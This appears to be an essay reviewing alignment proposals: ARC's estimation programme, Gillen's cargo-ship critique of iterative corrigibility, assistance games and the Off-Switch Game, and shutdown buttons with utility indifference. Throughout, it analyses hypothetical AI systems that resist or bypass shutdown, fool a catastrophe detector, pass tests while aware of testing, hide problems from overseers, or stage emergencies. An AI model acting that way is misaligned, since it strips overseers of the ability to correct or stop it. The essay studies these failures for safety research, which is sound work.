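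Real AI systems are trained rather than random, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* lists trained networks as an open problem, along with networks chosen by an adversary. Solving either problem probably requires access to the process that produced the network. Cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does with its inputs. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record structure as training adds it.

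By the cryptographers' standard, the estimation problem is a good place to put a difficulty. Outsiders can work on it without holding any view about alignment, and they can measure whether a new algorithm beats sampling. The rest of the programme is less developed. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Mike Winer, who speaks only for himself, lists what else the plan needs:

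- Tools that find structure in a network and turn it into advice for the estimator. ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and Winer says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
- A way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC has thought very little about this in concrete terms, but Winer believes it now comes down to a series of well-defined technical questions.
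- Something to align the model to, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores its outputs. He considers this the most neglected part of the programme.

The catastrophe detector depends on that last item. ARC accepts that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, and mostly leaves this problem to other work. Until someone solves it, even a perfect estimator would only measure how often the detector raises an alarm. For a model that had learned to fool the detector, the estimate could be close to zero. ARC has therefore turned one part of the difficulty into mathematics, but the part that remains in the detector is about as vague as before.

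Another problem is that alignment researchers may have less time than cryptographers, who have had decades to attack their main assumptions. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

### Wearing the difficulty down

Most engineers build a bad version, watch it break, find out why and try again, without waiting for proof that a design will work. AI companies have worked in much the same way, with some success. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

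Christiano suggests that this process might keep working because an AI that only roughly shares its overseer's preferences can still know that the overseer would want the approximation improved. It would then help correct itself, and would prefer to build successors that share the overseer's preferences too. He calls this a "basin of attraction" and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam, since small errors lead back towards the path. If such a basin exists, designers only have to get close enough at the start, and repeated correction can reduce the remaining errors.

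Jeremy Gillen disputes this in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025). He asks readers to imagine building a new type of cargo ship that they can test only on a lake. They must promise the customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The early ships leak, have too much drag or react badly to certain loads. The builders can see all these faults on the lake, so they fix them until the ship passes every test.

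Gillen says this part was easy, and that most of the work lies in modelling how the ocean differs from the lake. The builders have to make conservative guesses about the greatest stress waves can cause, work out how strong each component needs to be, and test the components one at a time. They also have to allow for rust, sea life, minor collisions and human error. Careful builders can succeed, but not if they only repair what went wrong on the lake, and builders who make blind changes until each fault disappears have no chance.

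For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm is its situation after it has helped run ten large research projects. By then it has made approved improvements to itself, learned to avoid its common mistakes and thought hard about its reasons for acting. Developers test it before most of this happens. When they find bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train against examples of it. The behaviour goes away, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test.

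Gillen says that the repair process "runs out of fuel", by which he means that people don't yet understand the theory well enough to extrapolate from safe tests to unsafe settings. A system might have habits that please its trainers but that it would drop after examining them. Or it might defer to its overseers only while it believes that they know more than it does. Such a system could pass every early test, and it couldn't warn anyone about the problem because it would also be guessing about how it will change.

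He objects to relying on repairs when nobody can predict what they will do under new conditions, not to moving the hard part in general. He exempts work that aims at a theoretical understanding of corrigibility, and he counts the attempt to elicit a model's latent knowledge as such work.

### Answers to the cargo ship

Gillen considers several answers, including that better tools for looking inside models and better predictions of how training generalises will catch more faults, and that each fault caught improves the odds. He agrees, but thinks the benefit levels off quickly once the visible faults are gone. Developers then have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To judge this, he imagines designs that would pass every available test and still go wrong later. After doing this for several pictures of how an AI might work, he concluded that the iterative path is "near guaranteed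 to fail".

That seems too strong for the method. Gillen admits that the exercise can overstate the risk, by rewarding people for inventing unlikely flaws, or understate it, if they can't think of the real ones. Nobody knows enough about how future AI will work internally to say how many of his imagined designs training would produce. His point about testing doesn't depend on that estimate, though, because even a long record of repaired faults gives developers little information about faults their tests can't reveal.

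Developers could also go through the dangerous changes slowly, testing and retraining the system throughout. Gillen replies that by then the system is a better researcher than the people testing it, and passing a test is not hard for a system that knows it is being tested. Reading its written reasoning might help, but some problems won't appear in it until after the change. He also notes that today's models already plan before they write, so a more advanced one could consider the consequences of writing a thought down.

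The comments raised some better objections. One reader asked why an AI that had started to change couldn't notice this and tell its developers. Gillen first answered that people usually stop endorsing a habit all at once. Others replied that people often keep habits they no longer endorse for a long time, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch doubts early, and agreed that catching them early sometimes works. If an AI's motives change as gradually, developers may get warnings, although he thinks the ways this can happen are varied and hard to catch.

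A sympathetic commenter suggested that optimists may think the ocean is not much worse than the lake. In that case, a ship twice as strong as the lake requires would be strong enough for the ocean. Engineers can build that margin into a hull because they know what strength is and how to increase it. It is less clear what it would mean to make an AI twice as corrigible as its tests require.

Another reader suggested a way to learn about the tenth year without waiting for it. Testers could scratch the paint on some bolted joints and leave them in warm seawater, where they would rust as much in about a month as they normally would in ten years. They could then load the joints until they break and compare the breaking force with the calculated force of a freak wave. The reader expects a mature field of AI safety to be full of dull tricks like this, which may well be right. The example shows that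 testers don't always have to choose between calm water and the storm. But the trick depends on knowing that rust is the danger and that warmth speeds it up without changing what it does to a bolt. AI developers would have to identify the equivalents of rust and warmth before they could trust a speeded-up test of a system's motives.

### Where the two camps part

Both camps accept that moving a difficulty can be worthwhile. Soares gives credit for work on part of the problem, and Christiano drops a method when he finds a plausible way it could fail. They disagree about what has happened in particular cases, which becomes clear when we ask the three questions about a load-bearing component.

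| Question | An answer that supports the proposal | An answer that supports its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Is the component easier to get right than the original problem? | People can state it without mentioning the proposal, and outsiders are making measurable progress on it. | Anyone who could supply it could already build an aligned AI. |
| Does the guarantee survive small errors in it? | A slightly wrong component makes the result slightly worse, or the system helps people to find the error. | One missed connection makes the estimate wrong by a factor of a trillion, or the system seeks out the error and exploits it. |
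| Can people check it before use? | A test reproduces the conditions that matter, as warm seawater does for rust. | A sound component and a faulty one would both pass every test that people can run. |

Christiano and Wentworth were mainly arguing about the first question. The basin of attraction is a hopeful answer to the second. Gillen uses the ship to argue that, for corrigibility, the answer to the third is currently no.

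Being able to test a component can make up for a low tolerance for error, and the reverse is also true. A fast factoring method would break a cipher that depends on factoring being difficult, but people have been able to attack that assumption in public for decades. Shipbuilders can't test in advance how a new hull will hold up in its tenth winter, so they make it stronger than they think it needs to be. A component that has to be perfect and that nobody can test in advance has neither kind of protection.

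## Proposals that rely on a correct prior over human preferences

Designers who can't specify what people want can have a machine learn it instead. In an assistance game, a human and a machine share one reward function, but only the human knows it. The machine starts with a prior over the reward functions the human might have and updates it by observing the human's actions. Researchers also call this model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where "inverse" refers to inferring a person's goals from their actions.

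The appeal of these proposals is that people need to supply only a starting guess about human values, rather than a correct statement of them, and the machine has a reason to accept correction. But correction works only if the starting guess is of the right kind, and critics think getting such a guess is about as hard as the original problem.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question of shutdown to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. U may be negative, and the robot doesn't know it but has a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch and going ahead. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

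| The robot's move | If the human would allow the action | If the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. A robot that waits therefore keeps the good outcomes and swaps every bad one for 0, which gives it an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. The best it can do without asking is the larger of E[U] and 0. The difference,

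Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

can't be negative. It is greater than zero if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. So waiting is never worse than the other moves, and it is strictly better if the robot has any doubt about whether the action is good or bad.

The result is closely related to a theorem about the value of information. Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the decision-maker can ignore it. In the game, the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. A bolt of lightning that might switch the robot off would give it no information about U, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

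### Two hotels

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. There is a 60% chance that the value is positive, averaging 30, and a 40% chance that it is negative, averaging −20. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10. If Rob asks first, Alice declines whenever the value is negative, so the expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

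Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 5 = 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The theorem still holds, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

Such a small advantage disappears if there is much misunderstanding. Let e be the probability that Rob mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes. With the first set of beliefs, Rob loses a fraction e of the 18 it would have gained and suffers a fraction e of the 8 it would have avoided, so asking is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e. With the second set, asking is worth 40.5(1 − e) − 0.5e = 40.5 − 41e.

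| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask first | Asking stops paying when e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | about 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | about 1.2% |

The 1.2% threshold is Neth's, and the 31% comes from applying his method to Russell's original figures. More generally, if booking looks worthwhile overall, with an expected gain G from the good cases and an expected loss L from the bad ones, asking is better than booking outright only when the chance of a misunderstanding, e, is less than L/(G + L). When Rob is almost sure that booking will do no harm, L is close to zero, and even a very small chance of a misunderstanding is enough to stop it asking.

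This does harm when Rob is more confident than it should be. Suppose Rob holds the confident beliefs, but the cautious ones are correct, and 5% of answers go astray. Rob's mistaken prior makes it important to ask, but also leads Rob to book without asking. Alice then gets 10 on average, whereas asking would have given her 18 − 26 × 0.05 = 16.7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did consider human error. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also analyse a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

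Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the human's choices follow U more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

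Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that is too unsure asks when it should act and gives up when it should ask. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. So the prior can be wrong about what the human wants, as long as it correctly reflects how much the robot doesn't know.

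### Neth's two objections

Neth argues that a machine might not value learning. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because it could be misleading. Designers might want such an agent, since many people are cautious in the same way. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also prefer not to learn.

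Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sensible machine would allow for the possibility that its updating might go wrong. Neth shows in other work that any such doubt, however small, creates some situation in which the machine does best to refuse free information. This defeats a guarantee that covers every case, but it doesn't establish how often such situations would come up.

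His other objection is that even a machine that values learning may not learn what people actually prefer. Engineers can repair a noisy microphone, but people also lie about their preferences, deceive themselves and give strategic answers. A machine that assumed people never do these things would be bad at dealing with them, so designers are unlikely to build one.

Rob can then learn from Alice's answer without deferring to it. If Alice says no and the error rate is 2%, the confident Rob still thinks there is about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. The hotel is worth an average of 45 to her if she would like it and −5 if she wouldn't, so booking it still has an expected value of almost 3. Rob is willing to listen to her answer, but he will book the hotel whatever she says. The theorem about free information still holds, but it no longer gives Alice any control.

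Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule an unreliable answer, provided that Rob's prior is reasonable. But the Off-Switch Game was meant to protect people from a badly specified reward function, and Neth says the correct prior is presumably just as hard to specify. In a higher-stakes case, Rob might be confident in a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and carry it out without asking.

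He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants provably beneficial AI. Interesting proofs need strong assumptions that real systems may not satisfy, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that apply widely. This is a good argument against calling the result a guarantee. His case that designers have gained nothing is weaker, because he assumes without argument that the prior is as hard to specify as the reward function.

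### A mistake the machine can't see

Rob at least knows that answers can go wrong. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a machine that doesn't know it has a programming error.

The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the machine calculates 2 + 52 = 54 instead of 2 − 52 = −50. A machine with this error values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so no recommendation from the human, or other evidence about the human's wishes, can stop it from taking the risky action.

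In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the human loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if the payoff in every other case were the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the human would do better not to play.

Carey then adds a "button state" to the risky path, where the human can tell the machine to shut down. This makes no difference if the machine treats the instruction as advice, because a faulty machine still expects to gain by carrying on. A hard-coded override does help, because the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine enters the button state anyway. A sound machine then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the game's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

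But if the faulty machine can bypass the button state, it will, and the game has a negative value again. Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, gives even a sound machine an incentive to switch itself off, so the human gets nothing. The second, utility indifference, gives a machine that shuts down the reward it would otherwise have expected. In his version, this works if bypassing the button state slightly lowers the machine's reward and fails if it slightly raises it, for instance because the machine can use the button's parts for something else.

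An earlier proposal was to have the machine follow orders for a trial period and defer permanently if its model predicted those orders badly. Carey imagines a machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name, so its predictions will look perfect. After the trial, it may choose the bad action every time. If the good action was to shut down, the machine will ignore shutdown orders forever.

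Carey argues that even if testing catches sign errors, a wrong prior or discount rate can do the same damage, and that any practical system will need many approximations in its beliefs and its rules for updating them. Because people most need a shutdown button when everything else has failed, he would rather rely on a small module with code simple enough for engineers to verify. The module would watch for shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the prior and the reward function are wrong.

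It is better to depend on the module than on a whole prior, because the module is much smaller and engineers can inspect it. The incentives are harder to get right, as the detour shows. Carey thinks a system that meets all these conditions is feasible, but he doesn't describe one.

### When the machine has learned everything it can

A machine can stop deferring to people even if it has no bugs. *Problem of fully updated deference* explains that the machine defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. It might do better to learn everything it can from them and then pursue the goal itself. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

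Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using a machine with three theories about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two theories is right. If it guesses or makes half of each, it can expect only half of the possible value. If humans would achieve more than half on their own, as judged by the true theory, the machine should let them switch it off. The more theories remain, the less humans have to achieve for shutdown to be the better choice.

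But the machine can also resist shutdown, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make whichever they prefer. The machine judges this better than shutdown, even though people want neither.

Leaving the machine with doubts that no evidence can settle doesn't help, because it would average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal. The outcome depends on what the machine believes once all the evidence is in. *Problem of fully updated deference* grants that a prior that reliably led to the right goal would solve most of the problem, since designers would only have to build a machine with that prior. As of 2017, no formal proposal for such a prior had survived criticism.

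An Astral Codex Ten post objected that designers no longer need to specify human preferences, but now have to specify the rules for inferring them, and get those right the first time. Russell replied by comparing the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. He said that writing an algorithm for it is real progress over guessing, and that by the post's argument "all of CS is 'just' kicking the can up a metalevel". Yudkowsky, responding to Russell, conceded that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he denied that this helps with shutdown, because a machine whose rule leads it to the wrong goal won't let anyone edit the rule.

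Russell also objected to the paperclips, arguing that the machine could only end up with them if its designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. If the prior leaves out the exact truth but includes something close enough to give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky thinks that any rule people now know how to state would be much further from the truth than that, and that the result would destroy everything of value.

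Russell is right that moving the problem up a level can be progress. Yudkowsky himself admits that the new problem is simpler, which makes this a useful reduction. They disagree about how large the remaining errors would be, and neither offered a way to measure them. Astral Codex Ten takes the central question to be whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

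### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing people's behaviour is not enough to infer their preferences, so designers cannot start with a very broad prior and rely on behaviour alone to identify the right ones. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which stands for all the reasoning, biases and mistakes that turn R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to infer both R and p.

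Many pairings of what a person wants with how they pursue it fit the same behavior equally well. Someone who wants to maximize a reward function R and acts sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants to maximize −R but always picks the actions that serve it worst. Someone who wants nothing and acts from fixed habits could also behave the same way. Watching for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same actions in every situation.

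Preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, does not pick out the sensible one here. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation by habit is likely to be simpler than any realistic account of human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, so this part of their argument needs a "reasonable" language, which nobody has precisely defined.

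The result applies to the hotel example. If Alice says no, she may dislike the hotel, or she may like it and always say the opposite of what she means. If Rob considers Alice equally likely to say what she means or the opposite, it learns nothing from her answer. This is equivalent to a 50% error rate, so with Russell's original numbers, asking is worth 18 − 13 = 5, less than the 10 from booking at once. The theorem's assumption that Alice is rational rules this out.

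Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about how people's actions relate to what they want. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some such assumptions. Assuming that people usually try to get what they want would rule out the contrary Alice. Subtler cases are harder, such as one in the Astral Codex Ten post. Its author had rewritten the post several times, frowning and sometimes cursing, and doubted that this revealed a preference for rewriting posts.

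Formal models tend to take assumptions about human preferences for granted. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the human's actions as signals of which "type" of person they are, where each type has its own tastes and degree of rationality, and assumes that the human and the machine both know the set of possible types. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether people have utility functions at all. If a machine assumes that a person has a utility function and is unsure only which one, no answer the person gives will make it reconsider that assumption. A reward function inferred from today's behaviour may also stop applying once the machine has changed the world.

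### Changing the rules of the game

Even with a good prior, the theorem depends on the details of the game. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes three of them, beginning with its length. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has one harmful action and one helpful one. If it proposes the harmful action and the human tells it to shut down, it would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better to do nothing that round and then propose the helpful action. The post fixes this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", so that an order to shut down means that no action available to the robot is worth taking.

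Over many rounds, the human also has to judge long plans and will make more mistakes. Asking for approval of small steps might help, but a commenter pointed out that sending bits over an internet connection is a series of small steps too, and nobody could judge those. Feedback also takes time. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

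This disobedience need not be a disaster, because the robots in the post mostly pause or look for more information and don't go ahead with what the human has just rejected. An adviser on the post defended such behaviour, saying he would want an assistant to ask only when it is really uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. Another commenter thought that human irrationality was mostly harmless if the robot knew exactly how people were irrational, and that the real danger was a mistaken model of them. Both arguments depend on the robot's prior over human preferences.

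Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the single round, the free feedback and the rational human, but let each player know something that the other doesn't. A user wants to delete some files, and only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. Only the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

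| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say no on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

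An assistant can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows. If the person lacks some of that knowledge, giving them more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a short message first can also make it defer less.

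The user gains from this, so the assistant isn't misbehaving. But a machine that knows much more than its users will often have a good reason not to ask them, so they will find it hard to tell it from a machine with a bad prior.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses a small set of specified utilities, which is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the same game. Designers then depend on formal definitions of concepts such as truthfulness and a working off switch, which are at least narrower than a prior over everything people might want.

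### Assistance games at scale

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a world based on Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant can't see the house plan. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next move.

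When working with a simulated human, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179, whereas an assistant trained to imitate an expert saved about four actions. People who built houses with it rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections, removing other wrong blocks after someone had removed one or two.

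This partly answers a complaint in the Astral Codex Ten post that nobody knew how to make deep learning systems play assistance games. It also shows that nobody has to write the prior by hand. The assistant learned its expectations from a collection of houses, and its model of people combined planning with data from 18 recorded sessions with five participants. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior was about as good as a prior can be. The reward was also exact, at one point for each correct block, and the human could not switch the assistant off.

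Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for chatbots that replaces the houses with a large set of written tasks. One language model would play the human and another would decide whether the task is complete, so the proposal would also depend on the second model's judgment. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most machines produced by ordinary training will treat their goals as settled rather than uncertain, in which case the theorem would not apply to them, but it acknowledges rival conjectures.

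*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a prior. A human and an assistant play many rounds, and the human's preferences can change between rounds, as long as the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on how the two play. In the long run, the pair earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm and the assistant to see the true reward after every round. An assistant that always found out exactly how much Alice had enjoyed her stay would hardly need a prior, but it would learn about irreversible mistakes only after they had happened.

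A much smaller experiment shows that a lopsided prior can outweigh the evidence from a human's actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) have a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. The human places a block at the side, which is the only sensible move for the shape they want and one of two sensible moves for the other. The move is therefore twice as likely if the human wants the right shape, and it raises the robot's probability for that shape from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.3, the new probability is 0.46, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move by the human can prevent this.

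The solution is for the human to choose the move as a deliberate signal, and for the robot to read it as one. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, a single move is then enough for the robot to identify the goal, whatever it believed before. This makes the prior's probabilities matter much less, but it relies in part on the human and the robot independently arriving at the same code. The true goal must also still be among those the robot considers. Lazarski and Fisac argue that such a robot responds better to people even when its model of them is inaccurate.

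### The prior and the three questions

A prior over human preferences is probably easier to get right than a full statement of those preferences. Russell and Yudkowsky agree on this, and a modest amount of data was enough for a prior over Minecraft houses. A prior over human values in general may still be very hard to get right, because it has to come with an account of how people's actions express what they want, and that account can't be learned only by watching people.

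Some errors in the prior harm deference more than others. If Rob only has the odds wrong, Alice's answers can correct them, as long as Rob is unsure enough to ask. Overconfidence is more dangerous because it removes Rob's reason to ask. If the prior excludes everything close to the truth, or a bug reverses the meaning of the evidence, more answers won't help.

People can check part of the prior before the machine is used. They can hold back some of the houses as a test, or count how often Alice dislikes a hotel that Rob was 90% sure she would like. They can't test preferences about an orange sky this way, because nobody has lived under one, and they would most want the machine to ask before carrying out a plan with such unfamiliar results.

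## Proposals that rely on a shutdown button

A shutdown button is supposed to stop a machine whatever it believes about people's wishes, which seems to avoid the problem of the prior, but a machine that can plan may find a way around the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He proposed making the AI indifferent by adjusting its rewards so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button.

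Proposals that rely on a shutdown button require the machine to know much less about human values than assistance games do. But someone still has to define what counts as pressing the button and what counts as shutting down, and explain why the machine would keep the button working.

### Two goals and a button

Soares and colleagues studied the idea in a model where the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o, and then takes a final action a₂. Observations in a set called Press indicate that someone has pressed the button. The agent assigns a probability to each observation given each first action, so it can predict how that action will affect the chance of a press.

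There are two utility functions, which score outcomes much as a reward function does. The normal function, N, is the programmers' first attempt to describe the task and may contain mistakes. The shutdown function, S, scores how well the agent shuts down. The designers have to combine them so that:

1. the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. it has no incentive to prevent a press;
3. it has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to;
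4. it builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. it otherwise pursues N.

The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and pays a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose an agent that runs a factory expects to score 10 from ordinary work, with a 40% chance of a press. It could hide problems from the managers, which costs 1 and lowers the chance of a press to 10%. Or it could stage an emergency, which costs 1 and raises the chance to 90%. The expected values are:

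- ordinary work: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4c = 6 + 0.4c
- hiding problems: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- staging an emergency: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent hides problems if c is below 7 and stages an emergency if c is above 10.2. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. An agent that strongly wants its button pressed may be more dangerous than one that doesn't want it pressed, because it has a reason to do harm until people press it. Goldstein and Robinson nevertheless propose making shutdown the agent's goal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), so that an AI that escapes human control would switch itself off instead of hurting anyone. They think the risk of manipulation is not so serious.

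A reward between 7 and 10.2 would work for this factory until circumstances change. If the agent wins a contract that makes ordinary work worth 100, a reward of 10 is far too small.

Penalties for deception and for blocking the button don't look promising either. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to building a small fridge into a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heat.

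### The correction term

Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that changes with the agent's prospects. The combined function is

U = N if o is not in Press, and U = S + f(a₁) if o is in Press,

where the correction term is

f(a₁) = E[N | no press, a₁] − E[S | press, a₁].

The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button. The second part takes away what it expects to earn from shutting down. Suppose S gives 5 for a clean shutdown:

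| First action | Chance of a press | N without a press | S after a press | f | Total after a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 40% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Hide problems | 10% | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Stage an emergency | 90% | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

The agent does its ordinary work, and the chance that someone will press the button no longer affects its choice. If someone does press it, f is already fixed, so the agent can raise its score only by taking the final action that S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

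As a side effect, until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues N and believes nobody ever will press it. Soares and colleagues proved that this leads to two failures.

One problem concerns successors and subsystems. Suppose the agent writes software for the cranes on a building site. Including code that stops the cranes when someone presses the button lowers N by 0.01. Without that code, the cranes keep moving after a press, and S is −1,000. With the code, N is 9.99 and S is 5, so the correction term f is 4.99 and the agent expects 9.99 whether or not the button is pressed. Without it, N is 10 and f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent expects 10 either way. The agent leaves the code out because f fully offsets the disaster. It would do the same however small the gain in N and however great the damage.

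The other failure is that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of N without a press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. It treats futures with a press as if they won't happen, which would make sense only if it had an Outcome Pump, a hypothetical device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be stopped whenever they fail. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press it.

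Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about the button might fix the second failure. The crane problem looked harder to them, because full compensation is what makes the agent indifferent. They concluded that nobody had yet solved the shutdown problem.

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* claims to meet all the desiderata, plus a sixth, by adding a penalty term and some physical design measures. The claim holds under stated conditions, including that the agent's normal goal contains no explicit incentive about the button. In a discussion of a later proposal, one critic who had spent about an hour on the paper expected Holtman's agent to build successors that resist shutdown. A defender replied that the agent does not build them in Holtman's simulation. The critic suspected a mistake in the proof but had not found one, so the objection is a reason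 to check the paper but does not refute it.

### What counts as a press, and what counts as stopping

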